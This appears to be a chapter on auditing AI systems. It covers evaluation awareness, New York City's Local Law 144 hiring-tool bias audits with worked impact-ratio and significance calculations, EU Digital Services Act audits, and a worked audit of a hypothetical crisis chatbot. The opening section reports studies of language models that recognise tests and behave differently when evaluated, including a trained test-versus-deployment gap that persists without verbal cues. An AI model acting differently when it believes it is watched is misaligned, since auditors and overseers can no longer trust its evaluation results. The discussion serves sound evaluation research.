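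A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is conflicting. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal signal of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and behaving differently, though it studied the change in behaviour closely in just one open model.

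Searching a model's written reasoning for phrases like "this is a test" can't rule out that the model behaves differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a harmless programming habit, more often in tests than in real work. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a 7-point gap remained between its behaviour in tests and in real work. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

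The chatbot company can already check this directly, because C3 has a clinician read a random sample of real conversations each week. Suppose the chatbot has no failures in 300 tests and six in 300 real conversations. If the true rates were the same, the chance of all six falling among the real conversations would be about 1 in 64. The auditor should then distrust the test, whether the chatbot recognised it as a test or the questions were unrealistic. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, in favour of sampling models when they don't expect it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI lab Transluce, objects that such samples can't reveal a problem before it happens. That is a good reason to do both, since the test can stop a bad Release and the sample can show whether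 the test is reliable.

The auditor can also make the test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations, with the users' permission, and sending it through an ordinary customer account, since some programs show the model the user's e-mail address. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, found that models can behave differently when they believe the user is a known AI researcher or works for certain AI organisations, though the effects were small on average. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread found that more realistic inputs reduced the internal signs of test recognition. Some tests will always be recognisable, however. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that certain dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI, so a model has good reason to be suspicious of them.

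Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test recognition with every safety result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators also need to see inside the model. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from that access, but it is right that evaluators cannot tell from answers alone whether a model behaved well because it noticed the test.

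Sometimes an evaluation produces no result worth reporting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. A financial auditor would call this a disclaimer. In such cases, a pass-fail scheme can record the criterion as "not assessed", with the reason, and withhold the overall pass until someone devises a test that works.

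## What happened where the law already required audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, but most employers have published nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether they had anything to publish. An audit that marked a criterion "not assessed" would at least show readers that something was missing. The European Union's yearly audits of the largest online platforms have avoided this uncertainty, but they have other problems.

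### What New York's law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to give job applicants a score, a classification or a recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one has three duties:

1. have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias no more than a year before using it,
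2. publish a summary of the results on its website,
3. tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The vendor that built the tool has no duties under the law, even though it usually holds the data. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. She calculates how applicants fared by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two, such as Asian women. The law doesn't require her to do this for age or disability.

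Employers can comply with Local Law 144 without meeting any pass mark. If a tool selects women half as often as men, the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. The employer may still be breaking federal discrimination law, which a different regulator enforces.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation. That comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

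### Fourteen criteria for a bias audit

Lam and colleagues turned these duties into 14 criteria, each with sub-criteria that specify the evidence required. Eight concern disparate impact, the legal term for when a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Three concern governance, and the other three risk assessment.

The disparate impact group opens with "The tool analyzed for disparate impact shall be defined." This matters because a hiring product may combine a CV screener with a program that scores video interviews, and a company could analyse only the part with good results. One sub-criterion requires the company to justify what it counts as a favourable outcome, since a tool can look fair when the outcome is an interview but unfair when it is a job offer. Another requires the company to list every setting that recruiters can change and disclose which of them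 affect the result.

Under the governance criteria, the company "shall have a party which is accountable for risks related to disparate impact". A sub-criterion requires this party to have influence over changes to the product, so a junior compliance officer whom the engineers ignore wouldn't be enough. The first risk assessment criterion is "The auditee shall have completed a risk assessment of the tool." The assessment must consider the people affected and rate each risk on more than one dimension, such as likelihood and severity.

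Local Law 144 requires neither governance nor a risk assessment. Lam and colleagues include both in their criteria because they doubt that an auditor can rely on a company's calculations without knowing who was responsible for them and which risks the company considered. Some of the disparate impact criteria, including those on error bars and statistical significance, also go beyond the law.

The authors' firm, BABL AI, has sold audits under this law since 2022. A longer list of criteria gives an auditor more to charge for, but it also makes the firm's audits harder to sell, because an employer can comply with a cheaper audit that covers only the ratios.

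The most surprising sub-criterion applies when a group's results fall below the usual warning level. The company then has to provide "justification for why the disfavored group is disadvantaged", but the tool doesn't fail. A company could therefore meet all 14 criteria with a tool whose results differ greatly between groups, if its explanation is persuasive.

### The impact ratio

The main number in a New York audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply to a bank, and its tool selects 120 of the men and 44 of the women:

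$$\frac{44/200}{120/400} = \frac{0.22}{0.30} \approx 0.73$$

US regulators have long used a ratio of 0.8 as a warning level, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio is a sign of possible discrimination and a reason to investigate further, but it isn't proof. Discrimination can also occur at higher ratios.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A significance test does, by comparing the gap between the two rates with the gap that luck alone might produce. Lam and colleagues require a z-test for samples of 30 or more. The bank selected 164 of its 600 applicants, or 27.3 per cent, so

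$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.22}{\sqrt{0.273 \times 0.727 \times \left(\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 2.07$$

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because a gap that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the tool treated men and women alike.

Now take a law firm with a quarter as many applicants and the same selection rates. Its impact ratio is also 0.73, but its z is only 1.04, and luck would produce a gap that large about 30 per cent of the time. A retailer with thousands of applicants can have the opposite result:

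| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 120 of 400 | 44 of 200 | 0.73 | 2.07 | Warning | Significant |
| Law firm | 30 of 100 | 11 of 50 | 0.73 | 1.04 | Warning | Not significant |
| Retailer | 3,000 of 10,000 | 1,300 of 5,000 | 0.87 | 5.11 | No warning | Significant |

If the law firm had selected one more woman, its ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the warning would have disappeared. The retailer gets no warning, although its gap is almost certainly real and about 200 women lost a place because of it. A drafter writing a pass-fail criterion would have to choose between the two rules or combine them, and each choice would fail different employers. Local Law 144 sets no such criterion, so all three employers comply by publishing their numbers.

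The law's formula also causes a statistical problem. Auditors traditionally choose which groups to compare before looking at the data, but Local Law 144 compares every group with whichever one did best. A small group that did well by chance one year can therefore make every other group look worse. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that one auditor said this undermined the test's validity.

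Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the law requires auditors to count how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) objects that employers set their own cut-offs, often somewhere other than the median. Say 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and exactly half of each group score above the median. The published ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 30 to 70, or 0.43.

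### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist or replace" in its rules. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

An employer might rank applicants by a tool's score (40 per cent), an interview (35 per cent) and experience (25 per cent). The tool has the most weight, so the employer needs an audit. A second employer uses the same tool but gives the interview 45 per cent, the tool 40 per cent and experience 15 per cent. It doesn't need an audit, provided that it doesn't use the score to overrule the interview. The tool has the same influence in both companies and may be just as biased.

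Few employers write such weights down, so in practice they decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final round of rule-making and found that the city had been warned about this. Civil society groups often asked it to delete the "substantially assist" test because it would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city did. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral, but later studies of compliance suggest that the test's critics were right.

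### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

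About 95 per cent of the employers had published no audit, but the study can't show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have had an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

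The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and shops or warehouses may behave differently. The search also took place early, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor. But audits still seem to have been scarce later. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year, until November 2024, and found 44 audit reports, including some that vendors had posted. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, whereas an industry survey found that over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover all such software, so the gap doesn't measure law-breaking either.

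Employers had a reason to keep bad results private, because publishing a ratio below 0.8 could give a federal regulator or a rejected applicant evidence for a case that would cost the employer much more than any fine under Local Law 144. Wright and colleagues, whose research overlaps with that of Groves and colleagues, report that several auditors told the Groves team about clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't reply when the researchers asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

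Most of the published results were favourable. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96 per cent, but its own count implies nearly 98. Auditors interviewed for the companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. If they are right, the published audits make the market look better than it is. The auditors' impression is weak evidence by itself, but one would expect such a skew when employers can choose whether to publish.

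Gerchick and colleagues report what looks like a contradictory figure: 53 per cent of the audits they studied had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. If each ratio had a 2.3 per cent chance of being low, independently of the others, an audit with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one:

$$1 - 0.977^{30} \approx 0.50$$

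A pass-fail rule that required every ratio to reach 0.8 would have failed about half of the published audits, even though nearly all the individual ratios were above 0.8.

### Gaps in the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, examined 116 audits from the 44 reports. A report can contain several audits because an employer may use a tool for different jobs. The most common problem was missing data. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and in several, they outnumbered those who had.

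The bank can show how much this matters. Suppose another 100 people applied without giving their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 44 out of 300. If all were women and the tool selected every one, it would be 144 out of 300. Dividing each by the men's rate of 0.30 gives the limits for the impact ratio:

$$\frac{44/300}{0.30} \approx 0.49 \qquad \frac{144/300}{0.30} = 1.6$$

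The published 0.73 could therefore be consistent with either serious discrimination against women or a strong preference for them. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that they have the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure falls to 28 per cent.

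The rules also let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is meant to avoid misleading ratios from tiny samples, but a minimum number of people would do that better than a percentage. An employer with 20,000 applicants may leave out a group of 399 people, almost twice the number of women who applied to the bank. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, this rule removed 20 per cent of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the law's weak points, even though their company built software to help employers comply with it.

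An employer can also rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and to use test data when there isn't enough real data. Some audits of the vendor HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had some identical results, and Gerchick and colleagues suspect that these came from the same calculations. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In one of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores would make almost any tool look fair because they don't depend on what the tool does.

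*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points to another gap in the rules, which let employers exclude periods of past data as long as they disclose the choice. An employer whose tool did badly during a spring recruitment drive could leave out the spring, mention this in a footnote and publish a better ratio. More generally, the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

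Auditors even differed in how they calculated impact ratios. By the law's definition, no ratio can be higher than 1, because the comparison group is the one with the highest rate. Yet 54 per cent of the audits had a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. This is one of the most precisely worded parts of the law, so a formula cannot be relied on to remove disagreement between auditors.

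### Auditors who supplied their own verdicts

Since the law doesn't define a pass, some auditors and vendors made up their own definitions. One vendor's dashboard marked every result green based only on test data. Another vendor claimed its audit ensured that its screening features were free of "any biases", but didn't publish how many applicants were in each group.

BABL AI, Lam and colleagues' firm, reported that tools had "passed" its standards, including in audits where the great majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm reported a failure. Its standards could still be strict, because a client whose tool fails can keep the report private or fix the tool first. But readers can't tell whether the standards are strict or lenient, so they learn very little from the word "passed".

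Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most thought the law was well meant but ineffective. Vendors often refused to hand over data, sometimes citing confidentiality agreements with the employer, and auditors had no legal power to insist. One auditor mentioned how easily a dishonest colleague could "pick rows that would give stellar results". A client with no record of its applicants' sex had assumed that half were women because half of the US population is, so the number of women in the audit had nothing to do with who had applied.

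Some employers also had another internal department do the audit and called it independent. Other interviewees combined auditing with advice, or avoided calling themselves auditors so they could sell advice. The 17 interviewees were volunteers from 42 people invited, and not every firm with published audits took part, so the study can show which problems exist but not how common they are.

The law did have some benefits. One auditor said that clients had to describe their AI system in a single document for the first time, and that their staff began to feel entitled to an opinion on it. In Wright and colleagues' survey, one company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, because the recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased, and no law requires an audit of them.

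Nobody has shown whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination in hiring. A study of its effect would require a list of which employers used which tools before and after July 2023, and neither the city nor anyone else has one.

### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's enforcement during the law's first two years, from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

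The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were only possible cases because the comptroller, like the Cornell students, faced uncertainty about who is covered. Even so, a few borderline cases can't explain the gap. Either the department's reviews were careless, or the duties are so vague that two public bodies can't agree on what counts as a violation, or both.

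The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, which works poorly because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. If an employer publishes no audit and sends no notice, an applicant has no reason to suspect a violation. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also report that the department handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and reviewed bias audits inadequately. They expect stricter enforcement because the department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

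The city's approach showed signs of change in 2026. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement, backed by more money and staff, though this prediction is about the department's work in general, which covers far more than hiring software. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city was also working on a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers.

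Federal policy has moved away from enforcing rules against disparate impact. A June 2026 memo argued that such enforcement contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). If federal agencies follow the memo, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low ratio, so more of them might publish, but they will also have less reason to fix the tool. New York's Local Law 144 depends on that outside pressure, because an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the law's requirements, however strictly the city enforces them.

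### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires a yearly independent audit of every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover the algorithms that recommend posts and select advertisements, though they aren't limited to AI. The auditor checks the platform against a long list of duties, from explaining why it removed a post to reducing the risks its service creates for elections or children.

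The European Commission decides which services are large enough to require an audit and publishes the list. A platform can challenge the decision in court, but it can't quietly decide that the law doesn't apply to it, as a New York employer can. Anyone can therefore find out whether an audit is missing.

The rules for these audits borrow more from financial auditing than New York's do. Auditors have to reach reasonable assurance, and before choosing their methods they have to analyse three kinds of risk, listed by Lam and colleagues as inherent, control and detection risk. For a platform's duty to keep out scam advertisements, the inherent risk is that scammers will try to place them, the control risk is that the platform's filters will let them through, and the detection risk is that the auditor's sample will miss those that got through. If an auditor finds that the inherent and control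 risks are high, they need a larger sample to keep the detection risk low.

#### Three possible findings

For each duty, the auditor gives one of three findings:

- Positive: the platform complied.
- Positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks that the platform used.
- Negative: the platform did not comply.

When Lam and colleagues surveyed AI audit laws in 2024, this law was the only one they found that specified the possible outcomes. The middle finding is still a pass, so the scheme is closer to a pass-fail audit than it looks. However, a nervous auditor can use the middle finding to avoid a confrontation. If a platform answers most complaints on time but not all, the auditor can call the delays either non-compliance or room for improvement, and the platform will argue for the second.

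The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any one finding is negative. A platform that breaks one minor duty out of dozens gets the same overall opinion as a platform that breaks half of them. A financial auditor would give the first a qualified opinion and might give the second an adverse one, but the Act has no qualified opinion. Readers have to read the findings on each duty to learn how serious a negative opinion is.

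The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. Most had hired one of the Big Four accounting firms, but X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, one of the two busiest auditors under New York's law. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion. The Act's strict rule for combining findings makes a negative opinion likely even for a platform that mostly complied, so the opinions are little help in judging which platforms were safest.

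#### Benchmarks and consistency

Some of the duties, such as publishing a report by a certain date, are easy to turn into a yes or no, but others are not. The Act requires measures against serious risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", words as open to dispute as "appropriate" and "sufficient" in ForHumanity's catalogue. To judge compliance, the auditor starts from the platform's own description of its controls and the benchmarks it uses to check itself. The platform proposes these benchmarks, though the auditor may criticise them.

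An older US practice shows the danger of judging a company by its own goals. When the Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor to check it against goals it set itself. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published before the first European audits, cites an assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period. The Fund uses "audit-washing" for audits that make a company look responsible without checking anything difficult, and blames the practice on a lack of clear standards.

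The published reports can't show how consistently auditors interpret a vague duty. Each platform normally has one auditor a year, so if one firm is satisfied with YouTube's protection of children and another is dissatisfied with TikTok's, the reason may be a difference between the platforms or between the auditors. The Commission could find out by giving two firms the same evidence and comparing their findings, as Marino and colleagues did with articles of the AI Act. Without such a test, audit results aren't a reliable basis for ranking platforms.

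#### What happens after a bad result

The Act requires more after an audit than New York's law does, and much more than a voluntary audit does. Facebook, for example, commissioned a voluntary audit of its civil rights record in 2018, under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The 89-page final report was harsh and described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all. The German Marshall Fund points out that no benchmark or mechanism existed to force change, so it was hard to say what failing the audit meant.

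Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives a less than fully positive audit opinion has one month to set out in writing how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It has to defend any refusal to the European Commission, which can read the report and open an investigation that may end in a fine. In New York, by contrast, employers whose audits show a low impact ratio don't have to explain it to anyone.

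### Closing the gaps with better drafting

Both laws use vague words, but the vagueness does more harm in New York because it affects whether an audit takes place at all. A vague duty in the European law still leads to a finding that the Commission can read and dispute, while a company in New York can decide that the vague definition of a covered tool excludes its own and publish no audit. Drafters should therefore take most care over the sentence that determines who needs an audit, and should leave as little of that decision as possible to the company.

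Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns an applicant's data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a covered tool, and would put every audit in one public collection. Neither change would expose an employer that doesn't disclose its software. To find such employers, the city could require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An inspector could then check the statement against the employer's software contracts. Thousands of employers with nothing to report would have to file a form every year.

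Wright and colleagues suggest that New York could also set a minimum impact ratio, though they admit that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. Setting a minimum before fixing the law's scope would probably backfire, because an employer with a bad ratio would have even more reason to declare its tool exempt. A minimum of 0.8 by itself would also fail the law firm, whose result could easily be due to chance, and pass the retailer, even though chance is an unlikely explanation for its result.

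A better criterion would combine the ratio with a significance test and allow a third finding when there is too little data to decide. The bank would fail, and the law firm would be "not assessed" until it had more applicants. The retailer is harder to judge because its gap is real but small enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Someone with public authority would have to decide whether 200 women a year is acceptable.

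## Carrying out an audit, from scope to published opinion

New York's auditors had no agreed procedure for applying their formula, which is one reason their reports are so hard to compare. Lam and colleagues divide an audit into five stages: the auditor scopes the target, collects documents, verifies them, publishes a report and certifies the outcome. ForHumanity's manual adds a written plan near the start and rules for renewing or withdrawing the certificate at the end. Suppose the chatbot company now hires an auditor to check it against its five criteria on crisis help.

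### Fixing the target of evaluation

The auditor and the company first agree on the target of evaluation, which is the exact system, version, uses and supporting processes that the audit covers. ForHumanity requires the company to define it in the contract. The company must draw a diagram of where data enters and leaves, mark which part is AI, explain its purpose, and justify leaving out any neighbouring system that appears in the diagram. The target can include things that aren't AI if the system needs them to work properly.

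The chatbot company offers the same model on a website, in a phone app and in a version for schools, which has different standing instructions. The company would probably propose "our chatbot" as the audit target, but that doesn't specify which version to audit. A usable target might be Release 12, as adults in Britain use it on the website and in the app. It would include the standing instructions, the safety filters, the list of crisis services, and the company's routines for testing the chatbot and correcting its failures. The auditor would not examine the schools' version.

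ForHumanity doesn't allow a target that the public is likely to misinterpret. A parent who sees the certificate on the company's home page may well assume it covers the chatbot her son uses at school. The company should add the school version to the target or name the exclusion on the certificate.

A narrow target can also mislead in less obvious ways. Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", in which the auditor is right about the thing she examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company:

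- The company has many models, and the auditor saw the best-behaved one.
- The settings changed after the test, for example because someone relaxed a filter.
- Each part is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm when other software sets it to work through a long series of steps.
- The public product is secure but the stored copy of the model isn't, and a thief can run a stolen copy without any of the safeguards.

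They conclude that auditors should audit the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is convincing for a frontier AI developer, which has unreleased models and much worth stealing. For the chatbot company, such a broad audit would cost more than its findings are worth, and auditors can honestly choose a narrower target as long as they label it as such in the report.

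### Agreeing the plan

Under ForHumanity's rules, the auditor writes a certification plan that lists the people involved, the applicable laws, the documents she expects, her test dates and any access she needs to buildings or networks. The audit opens with a meeting to confirm the scope and closes with one at which the company receives either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor record her questions, measures and pass marks in advance but remain free to change the scope when something unexpected turns up. A sensible compromise is to fix the pass marks and let her widen the scope freely, but narrow it only if the report explains why.

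The plan should also protect the tests from the company. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on the auditor's test material without her consent. She can plant "canary" data in the material to check later whether a model was trained on it.

They want the auditor to draw an adverse inference if the company refuses access without a good reason, which means assuming that the missing evidence was unfavourable. They cite the standards for financial audits, although a financial auditor whose client withholds evidence ordinarily disclaims an opinion and doesn't find the accounts wrong. A pass-fail audit needs the stricter rule, because if a refusal led only to "not assessed", a company with evidence of a failure would always do better to withhold it. The auditor can keep "not assessed" for tests that didn't work.

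### Collecting documents and verifying them

Lam and colleagues have the auditor judge each criterion twice. She first reads what the company submits, asks for more where the evidence is insufficient, interviews staff and reaches a preliminary finding. She then checks whether the evidence is true before giving a final finding.

Criterion C4, which requires the head of engineering to correct each logged failure within 14 days, shows why the second judgement matters. Over the year, the company's clinician read 2,600 real conversations and logged three failures. According to the incident register, engineers closed them after 4, 9 and 11 days, so the preliminary finding is "met". The auditor then gets the release history from the company's servers and compares it with the register. The engineers had finished the third correction on day 11, but the company held it back for a scheduled release,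 and it reached users on day 23. Nobody had falsified the register, which recorded when the engineers finished each correction, but the final finding is "not met" because the third correction reached users after the 14-day limit.

Some ways of verifying evidence are much stronger than others. Lam and colleagues suggest examining official communication logs, or watching an employee repeat a calculation during an interview. Watching a calculation confirms the arithmetic but not the input data. The New York employer that assumed half its applicants were women could have calculated its impact ratios correctly in front of an auditor, but the ratios would still have been based on that assumption.

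Under ForHumanity's manual, an auditor can satisfy a requirement for physical testing by reading more records. Physical testing is the only one of the manual's six kinds of evidence that isn't a document, but the manual counts an examination of past records as one form of it, alongside technical tests and demonstrations by staff. Drafters can prevent auditors from substituting records by naming the form of testing they want, as C4 does by specifying a repeat of the failed conversation.

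Specialists who share an audit also need to tell each other what they find. In Lam and colleagues' page-break example, the auditor who reads about the page break in the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, because the company may have calculated those ratios from the wrong outcome.

### Running the tests or checking the company's tests

Criterion C2 lets the Crisis Safety Lead approve a Release only if that version had no failures in 299 test conversations. The auditor could run 299 conversations of her own or verify the company's run.

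If a clinician needs 20 minutes to judge a conversation, a full run takes about 100 hours. Repeating 60 conversations takes only 20 hours, but 60 passes are weak evidence about a 1 per cent limit. If the true failure rate were 2 per cent, twice the limit, the auditor would have a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure:

$$1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 0.70$$

She would miss the problem three times in ten. A repeat of this size can expose an invented log or a chatbot that fails often, but it can't replace the company's 299 tests. She also has to confirm that the log is genuine by matching its entries to server records, reading the transcripts the company scored as passes, and checking that the version tested was Release 12. At the chatbot company, everything matches. Her own 60 conversations, sent through an ordinary customer account, all produce Crisis Help when they should, so she finds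 C2 met.

An auditor's main job is to judge the system, not the tests, so she isn't reviewing her own work when she reports the results of tests she ran. A laboratory that measures the lead in a tin of paint is in the same position. She would be reviewing her own work if she had designed the company's test set or advised the company on how to pass. Lam and colleagues fairly worry that an auditor may defend tests she ran herself, and with direct testing nobody else checks them. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods well enough for another auditor to repeat them.

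A more serious weakness of verification is that the auditor will miss whatever the company's tests miss, such as mentions of suicide late in a conversation. She should therefore write and run some tests herself wherever a failure would directly hurt someone, and rely on verification for the rest. In a company with hundreds of algorithms, she could pick a few at random to test directly.

### The opinion on the chatbot

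The company objects to the finding on C4. It argues that "correct" means finishing the correction, which its engineers did on day 11. The auditor replies that C4 lists a repeat of the failed conversation as evidence, and anyone who repeated it on day 14 would have received no crisis number. The wording allows both readings, so the report should include the objection and the reply. The drafter should change "correct each failure" to "release a correction for each failure".

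Experts disagree about whether a company may repair a fault before the auditor publishes. Brundage and colleagues accept such repairs, but ForHumanity's manual allows no "feedback loop" from the auditor to the company. Lam and colleagues let the company read the draft, but only to point out factual errors and serious omissions. The disagreement hardly matters for C4, because no repair can change what happened last year. The company can start releasing urgent corrections immediately, and the next audit can check whether it did.

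The auditor finds the other four criteria met, but one "not met" decides the outcome. Her opinion might read:

> Between 1 and 26 March we examined Release 12 of the company's chatbot, as adults in Britain use it on the website and in the phone app. In our opinion, the company met criteria C1, C2, C3 and C5. It did not meet C4, because one of three corrections took 23 days to reach users, and the limit is 14 days. The company therefore does not meet the crisis-help criteria as a whole, and we have not issued a certificate. We obtained reasonable assurance for these findings. We did not examine the version for schools, or any risk other than a failure to offer crisis help.

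A financial auditor might have given a qualified opinion in a similar case. A pass-fail audit doesn't allow one, so the auditor has to state in the opinion which criterion the company failed and by how much. Here a correction arrived nine days late, and without that detail readers may assume the failure was far worse.

### What the report contains, and how its faults show

Lam and colleagues want every public report to contain the findings, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. ForHumanity's list is longer and includes the software and hardware versions inspected, the actual dates of inspection, any departures from the plan and, if the company failed, its deficiencies. The auditor keeps a copy for seven years.

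ForHumanity's auditors write a private report for the company and a public one, whose contents depend on local law. Where the law requires little, the public version could be nearly empty. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

A careful reader can find many of an audit's faults in the report, often by noticing what is missing. If the scope was too narrow, the list of exclusions may be short or absent. Every audit leaves something out, so a report that lists no exclusions is a bad sign. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to list everything she left out and why, including anything the company refused to show her.

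Readers can check whether the auditor tested an old version by comparing the version number and inspection dates with the product now on sale. If the chatbot company is selling Release 14 by June, an opinion on Release 12 describes a product that customers no longer use. The tested version may also have differed from the public one from the start. An auditor can check this by comparing a statistical signature of the tested model with that of the model customers get.

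Readers can tell from the verbs in an audit report whether the auditor verified the company's documents or simply relied on them. "The company has a process for reviewing failures" probably means that the auditor read a manual, and "management confirmed" means that she asked someone. "We repeated" and "we compared" describe actual checks. If the report doesn't summarize the work performed, readers can't tell what was checked.

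Some reports reach no conclusion, which New York's law allows because a list of impact ratios is enough. Elsewhere, according to Lam and colleagues, most auditing efforts publish neither outcomes nor procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. By contrast, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its reasons, each of which Anthropic can dispute, were that the staff survey behind the argument had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers.

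### Renewal and withdrawal

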